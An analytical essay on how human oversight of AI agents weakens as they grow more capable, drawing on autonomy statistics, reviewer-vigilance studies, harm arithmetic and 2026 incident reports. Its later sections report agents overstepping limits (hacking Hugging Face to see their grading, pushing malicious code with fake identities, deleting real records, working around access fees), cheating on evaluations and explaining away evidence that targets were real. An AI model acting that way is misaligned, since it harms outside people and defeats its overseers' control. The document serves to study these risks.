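Three cars driving into the same closure suggests a shared fault. When a person misreads a line of traffic cones, the driver behind may well read it correctly, but every car in Waymo's fleet runs much the same software. The 271 million miles on surface streets also provided little evidence about freeway construction zones. The number of closures the cars have encountered is a more useful measure of that evidence than the miles they have driven. By the 3/n bound, Waymo's cars would have to pass 3,000 closures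 without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in a thousand.

Waymo brought back supervision only where the failures had occurred. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, while its cars give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can help a car that gets stuck, which is why Reimer calls the service "highly automated" rather than autonomous. Supervision of the cars on city streets is closest to the third of the four degrees described earlier, in which a person is alerted only when something seems wrong.

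### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah set a similar progression for a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the terms that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

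By the 3/n bound, 100 patients without a mistake would show an error rate below 3%, and 500 would show one below 0.6%. If a review costs $20 and catches 90% of errors, a 0.6% error rate is low enough to stop reviewing every case as long as an error costs less than about $3,700. That seems reasonable for acne, mainly because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and most people who react badly can stop using them. The same 500 patients would be very weak evidence for letting an AI system start people on blood thinners.

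The weekly sample is meant to catch later changes, and a larger sample is more likely to catch them. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose to 5%, they would have a 36% chance of seeing no errors in a given week, but only about a 2% chance of seeing none in four weeks. They would have to judge the decisions rather than the results, because a skin treatment can take weeks to work or cause problems.

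A count of patients is also evidence only about the version of the system that treated them. If Nolla Health replaced the underlying model after the 450th patient, physicians would move on to weekly samples after seeing the new model treat only 50 people, which is only enough to show that its error rate is below 6%.

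## How supervision changes as agents improve

Utah's pilot sets out in advance when physicians may stop approving every prescription. Most people who use agents have no such schedule. As they get used to an agent, they stop approving each action and start running several agents at once, so each action gets less of their attention.

### How much people let an agent do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents customers built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and had barely changed for months. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

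This rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and ambition explain part of it, and that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate of a nearly five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, though it notes that the two figures are not directly comparable. But METR's figure is for 50% success, which is a low standard for work that nobody checks. So short turns may reflect users' good judgment as much as unused autonomy.

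People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. But users can interrupt only after noticing a problem, so the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes they miss. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

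As one would hope, Anthropic's own staff intervened less as the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

When customers' agents worked on the simplest tasks, a person was involved in some way in 87% of their actions, according to ratings by Claude. On the most complex tasks, the figure was only 67%. People can't practically approve every step when a task has hundreds, so they are least involved in the tasks where an agent has the most chances to go wrong.

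By June 2026, two months before Anthropic made auto mode the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that skips approval. This figure comes from *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post that summarizes data from Anthropic.

### More agents than one person can follow

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, OpenAI reported in September. In October, they averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase according to The Rundown AI. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average.

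These 5.7 workdays come to about 46 hours of agent activity a day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking it would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of activity. With only two hours a day for checking, that falls to about two and a half minutes.

Running time overstates how much there is to check. An agent that monitors a training run can add many hours without producing much to read. The peak agent counts also include subagents, which other agents start to do part of a job, so four agents running at once may be working on a single task. Even so, a researcher in this position can't approve each action and will probably look mainly at results.

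OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users of agents, but use is growing in other departments too. OpenAI reports that from November 2025 to June 2026, median use at the company rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Many agents elsewhere still work under close supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

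### Why reviewers miss more of the failures that remain

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. She argued that when the system usually runs well, its operators get little practice and lose track of what it is doing, so they are poorly prepared to take over.

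Experiments on attention support this. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch for rare signals and found that their detection rate fell steeply within the first half hour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes the later research, which found that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with 3% for people without the aid.

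As failures become rarer, each check is also less likely to catch one. If a reviewer catches 90% of failures and a check costs $20, catching one failure costs about $220 when the agent fails 10% of the time and about $2,200 when it fails 1% of the time. A company that pays reviewers for each failure they catch would have to pay ten times as much per catch to get the same effort. Bastani and Cachon similarly concluded, in work cited by *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

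A reviewer may check less simply because errors are less likely, even without being tired or bored. In an experiment for *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs with a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time. Nine lookups were enough to see every line. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it made about five more lookups for each tenfold rise in that rate. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people.

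The remaining failures are also harder to see. As agents get better at recovering, the mistakes that produce an error message disappear first, and silent ones like a booking for the wrong Portland make up a growing share of the rest. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of obvious failures and 25% of subtle ones, and a new agent removes most of the obvious ones:

| Per 1,000 tasks | Old agent | New agent |
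|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures | 80 | 10 |
| Subtle failures | 20 | 20 |
| Failures the reviewer catches | 81 | 14.5 |
| Share of failures caught | 81% | 48% |
| Undetected failures | 19 | 15.5 |

The new agent fails 70% less often, but undetected failures fall by less than a fifth, even though the reviewer is as careful as before. If the reviewer also becomes less attentive and catches only half as many failures of each kind, about 23 failures go undetected, more than with the old agent.

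This effect has a limit, because undetected failures can't outnumber total failures. Once an agent fails fewer than 19 times in 1,000 tasks, it produces fewer undetected failures with no review than the old agent did with careful review. Supervision is therefore most likely to disappoint when an agent is good enough that people review it less carefully but still fails fairly often.

### Experiments on people who check agents

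Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests from an agent, according to the blog post. While 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in isolated environments, the researchers replaced a routine permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

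Fatigue explains only part of this result, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. A permission request shows a command but little about what it will affect. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their company's database.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of single requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed for a whole job. The 97% alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The rejections show that people read plans and are willing to say no, but not that they are good at spotting dangerous plans, since they may just want the work done another way.

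*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which produced no visible sign. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the researchers call the evidence suggestive, but it fits the idea that a failure makes people check more carefully, but only for a short time.

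Better displays of an agent's work help supervisors less than one might expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed small but important errors when they had a long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so speed and user satisfaction are not enough to judge whether a display improves supervision.

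### Code review when output doubles

Programmers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it goes into the main program, so researchers have a long record of human checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. The share that reversed earlier changes, a rough sign of mistakes, did not rise.

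This is some evidence that review can cope with much more AI-written code. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

But the review process behind those results had changed a great deal. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

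The stable reversal rate may therefore reflect the agents and the automated reviewers more than human review. It is also a coarse measure, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and code that is merely hard to maintain may stay in place for years. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

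Public software projects show a similar decline among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a change in AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rate stayed near 80% for changes without traceable AI use and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with it. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come from who uses AI rather than from AI itself. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already unusually low, at about 50%, in early 2024, before agents were in use.

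A survey and interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more code changes. The interviews suggest that teams often adopt AI review because they are already struggling with the volume. Developers also have to check the AI's comments, and 89% of those surveyed did so.

### An eleven-hour run at Google

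Google's engineers, like Nuro's, have left an agent running overnight and reviewed its work afterwards. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe such a run in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. They asked the agent to remove any noticeable slowness added by Google's Agent Development Kit, without changing the kit's public interface. The kit is a free toolkit for building agents, with about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files.

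In a first attempt, which lasted two hours, the agent had only a one-paragraph instruction. It spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it edited the toolkit, and found real causes of delay. But it also subtly changed a public data format, despite the instruction, and ran only 216 of the nearly 17,000 tests.

For the second attempt, the engineers put the team's guidelines in the project's files and used a setting that keeps the goal in view throughout a long run. They also asked the agent to open a single pull request and not merge it. The agent started at 9:11 p.m. and worked for 11 hours. Three minutes before the end, it found a bug in its own code, and it reran all 16,892 tests before stopping.

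The pull request contained six optimizations across 32 files. Reviewers accepted two and rejected four. One accepted change filters a session's history before copying it, instead of copying everything first. The other loads large components, such as those for live video, only when a program needs them. Together they cut preparation time in long sessions by about 40% and made the toolkit start 21% faster.

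Running every test did not separate the two good proposals from the four that reviewers rejected. An agent free to merge its own work would have merged all six. Google published this example to promote a new model, so it is probably better than a typical run, which makes the four rejections stronger evidence that agents' work still needs review.

It was also an easy case for the reviewers, partly because they had a single pull request from a new model and two thirds of its proposals were unacceptable, so close reading quickly found problems. If a later model made one bad proposal in 60, reviewers would have to read about ten such pull requests to find one. A team that ran ten agents every night would have that much to read each morning.

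### Using limited attention well

When people can't check everything, a system's ability to pick out the results that need checking matters a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its results and the other 29.6%. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with about a third more review work.

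Companies also need to know how many failures their reviewers catch, but ordinary work doesn't reveal the ones they miss. Companies can measure this directly by planting known errors, as Anthropic did in its test. Airports do the same with X-ray screeners, sometimes adding the image of a weapon to the scan of a harmless bag. Planted errors also mean that reviewers see failures more often. But if the effect of a visible failure fades as quickly as *Looks Fine to Me* suggests, a company would have to plant errors often, and someone would have to make sure none took effect.

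A second AI model can take over routine checks, so that people have fewer requests to consider. In Cursor, a programming tool, the reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. The share of actions blocked doesn't show how good a reviewer is, because one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. A reviewer will miss any mistake it shares with the agent.

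### What developers disclose

Supervisors would know better where to look if developers published how their agents fail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched for public information on 30 prominent agents. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each, such as test results and limits on what the agent can do, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and the index found no information on outside testing for 23.

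Only four agents had their own system card, a document about safety: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that developer may have published tests of the model alone. Those tests don't cover the tools, permissions and stopping rules that another company adds, and a customer supervising the agent has to deal with all of these.

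Business products had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Business agents are also often the least supervised, because an event such as an incoming email can start them with nobody present. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

The index covers only public information, so a developer with an empty entry may still have done testing. It describes products as of the end of 2025. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

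## How greater capability changes the harm agents can do

The harm a company's agents do in a month depends on how much work they get as well as on how often they fail:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of undetected failure × harm per failure

A better model usually fails less often, but people also give it more tasks and trust it with work where a failure does more harm. Total harm can therefore rise even as the agent improves.

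### More work can outweigh fewer failures

Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a month, and in 2% of them something goes wrong that nobody catches in time, at an average cost of $500. The company then has 20 undetected failures and $10,000 of harm a month. A new model halves the failure rate to 1%, and the company gives its agents eleven times as much work, about the increase in agent running time at OpenAI in 2026. It now has 110 undetected failures a month, which cost $55,000. To keep the harm at $10,000, the new model would have had to cut the failure rate to 0.18%.

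The company may still be pleased, because it gets eleven times as much done and the harm per task has fallen from $10 to $5. If people would otherwise have done the extra tasks, they would have made mistakes too, so the harm added by using agents for those tasks is only the difference. Total harm matters more to outsiders who suffer from the failures and get none of the benefit.

How far the failure rate falls also depends on which tasks people give the new model. On METR's curve, an agent's success depends only on the length of the task relative to the agent's horizon. The table starts with an agent that has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the average slope from METR's original tasks. A year later, its successor has a horizon ten times as long, which is what doubling every 3.6 months gives:

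| | Tasks | Length of each | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1,000 | 1 hour | 8.2% | 82 |
| Successor, same work | 1,000 | 1 hour | 1.2% | 12 |
| Successor, eleven times as many tasks | 11,000 | 1 hour | 1.2% | 131 |
| Successor, tasks ten times as long | 1,000 | 10 hours | 8.2% | 82 |

These counts include failures that somebody catches. If the company keeps its tasks the same, failures drop by 85%. But if it uses the better agent for jobs ten times as long, the agent fails as often as the old one did, and each failure spoils ten hours of work instead of one. Users of OpenAI's Codex have been giving it longer jobs.

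### Longer tasks, wider permissions and later discovery

When an agent can do more, a single mistake can cause more harm, even if the mistake is no more likely than before. A booking agent that buys one ticket to the wrong Portland wastes perhaps $400. If it makes the same mistake while arranging travel for a 40-person conference, it buys 40 wrong tickets for $16,000. If it can also book the hotel and pay a deposit on meeting rooms, it does so in the wrong city too.

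Some failures keep doing harm until somebody notices. An agent that wrongly refunds $50 to each of 40 customers an hour loses $2,000 if someone spots the error after an hour, and $22,000 if it runs overnight for 11 hours. For such failures, halving the time to discovery prevents as much harm as halving the failure rate. Agents make early discovery harder because they typically work several times faster than people, often with nobody watching.

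The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that because agents act autonomously, people find it harder to intervene before a failure does harm. It also says that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

### Mistakes and competent misbehaviour

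In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database and wrongly told its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored. The deletion was a mistake because it served neither Lemkin's goals nor the task. A more capable agent should make fewer such mistakes.

An agent can also do harm by succeeding at something nobody wanted it to do, such as breaking into a system because the data it needs is there. Greater capability makes this kind of failure worse. The expected-harm formula needs a separate term for it:

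expected harm = number of tasks × (rate of mistakes × harm per mistake + rate of unwanted attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success)

If an agent attempts something seriously unwanted in one task in 10,000 and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, it succeeds once in a million tasks. A more capable model that attempts it equally often but succeeds half the time would succeed once in 20,000 tasks. To return to one success in a million, that model would have to make attempts fifty times less often.

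Researchers at Anthropic use the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by altering records to protect another model. In each of the main incidents of 2026, agents instead went beyond their limits while trying to complete their assigned task.

### The incidents of 2026

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police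 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed the false tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude ran into a restriction, such as a fee for access to data, and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The false tip looks like a plain mistake by a weaker model, while the workarounds required some skill.

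The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

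The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity had gone undetected for up to three days because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. These conditions differ a lot from ordinary use, but Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

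Agents at OpenAI did get into other organizations' systems that month. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how an evaluation was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) adds that the agents reached customers' systems at other AI infrastructure companies, and that OpenAI found more affected organizations than it had first reported.

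The activity leading up to the breach began in May (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), eight days after the main attack started and roughly two months after the earliest activity.

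Other cases involving OpenAI's agents became public in September. In one, agents attacked a public software repository. In another, agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to share work on their tasks. From 26 May, some of them posed as its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki many months before this was public, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

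Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models got into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for an agent to do a great deal before anyone reads the log.

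One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of agents' work but missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

### Telling a mistake from misbehaviour

The Opus 4.7 incident began with a mistake much like booking the wrong Portland. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, almost never questioned this, and acted on it competently. A weaker agent could have made the same assumption and achieved nothing, so greater capability can also make a mistake more harmful.

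Supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the agent stops can help tell the two kinds of failure apart. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, despite strong evidence against this. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

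Similarly, when AISI replayed its July test, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the model's rate of attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, also found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. Giving the model more knowledge would not fix a failure like this, because it could already give the right answer.

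### Whether newer models are safer

Some evidence suggests that better models will also be safer. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In AISI (2026), a follow-up to the July incident, newer Claude models also attacked less than Mythos 5.

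Anthropic attributes this to better training. It reports that the habit of explaining away unwelcome evidence has become less common across its released models, and that more alignment training, which teaches a model to respect its users' intentions and limits, reduced the habit further. If that is right, companies can make models behave better as they make them more capable.

The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, which makes these results hard to interpret. A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it recognizes the test, or worse because it believes its target is simulated. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. This is less reassuring because Mythos 5 made the same statement while attacking real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used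 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over how much of the improvement comes from training and how much from awareness of being tested.

Capability alone doesn't seem to determine whether an agent does more or less harm. Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.7 and, in Anthropic's assessment, more worrying. An unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5 behaved better, and stopped its attack once it recognized that its target was real. This may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

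AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counted how often a wider range of models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the wrong system. Every model did so at least some of the time, but the more capable ones did so neither more nor less often. AISI concludes that the details of training have a large effect. The evidence therefore supports the claim that companies can train newer models to behave better, but not that greater capability alone improves behaviour.

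AISI also points out that cheating can become more harmful even if its rate stays the same, because a more capable model may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. People cannot rely on asking the model either, since models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it.

### When limited ability is the safeguard

The opposing view is that each gain in capability removes some of the protection that models' limited abilities have given people so far. Anthropic's case for safety rests partly on that protection. One of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's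 *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR reviewed that part of the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

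How long limited ability will protect people depends on how fast it is disappearing. Imagine a harmful project that would take a skilled person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work. The best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. If that keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the two curves used earlier for long tasks give these chances of success for a single attempt:

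| Time after September 2026 | 50% horizon | Success, logistic curve | Success, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 40 hours | 1.5% | almost 0 |
| 6 months | 127 hours | 3.9% | almost 0 |
| 12 months | 403 hours | 10% | 0.02% |
| 18 months | 1,280 hours | 23% | 7% |
| 24 months | 4,064 hours | 46% | 43% |

The curves give different chances of success today but nearly the same chance after two years. With a constant hazard, agents' limited ability makes almost all attempts fail in the first year, but this protection has largely gone by the end of the second. A year without successful attempts would therefore be weak evidence about the next. On the logistic curve, the chance that an attempt succeeds rises 2.7-fold in the first six months. A fall in the rate of attempts from 80% to 30%, as in Anthropic's simulation, would cancel that rise, but the company would need another improvement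 of the same size in the following six months.

The dates in the table could be far off. Nobody tries to stop the agent on METR's tasks, while a long project that has to stay hidden from people looking for it is much messier. No one has tested either curve on tasks close to 5,000 hours long. But many copies of a model can try, and one success may be enough to cause the harm.

Rapid growth makes safety assessments go out of date quickly. The Risk Report covers the period up to 15 July, and METR's review appeared on 20 October, a gap long enough for time horizons to nearly double. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and at the current pace horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports. Progress may also be uneven. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger.

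METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, reached a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on existing tests.

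### Outside controls and a shelved release

Kapoor and Narayanan fall between these two views. They expect controlling agents to do more to prevent harm than perfecting their motives, and they argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. In the formula, control lowers the chance that an unwanted attempt succeeds, whatever the reason for the attempt. They also favor making AI companies liable for what their agents do.

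Anthropic's tests give this view some support. Its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. However, controls that depend on an agent's own account can fail when the agent does. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated and the harm as not real.

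Kapoor and Narayanan also see the incidents as evidence that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while agents are still far from causing serious harm and are bad at hiding their traces. This is true of the known incidents, but well-hidden ones would not be among them. Anthropic's search of 481 million records makes it less likely that its own agents did anything worse unnoticed, though an automated scan first narrowed the records to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. AISI is less confident that agents are still far from causing serious harm. It writes that several attempts in its July test came close to success, and that human vigilance stopped them where no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

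Companies can also withhold a model from the public. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

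The decision shows that a newer model can be worse behaved and that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of it. But withholding a model protects only people who would have encountered it after release. All the 2026 incidents described here happened while developers or evaluators were testing models or using them internally. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety, a measure that takes effect before a model is finished.
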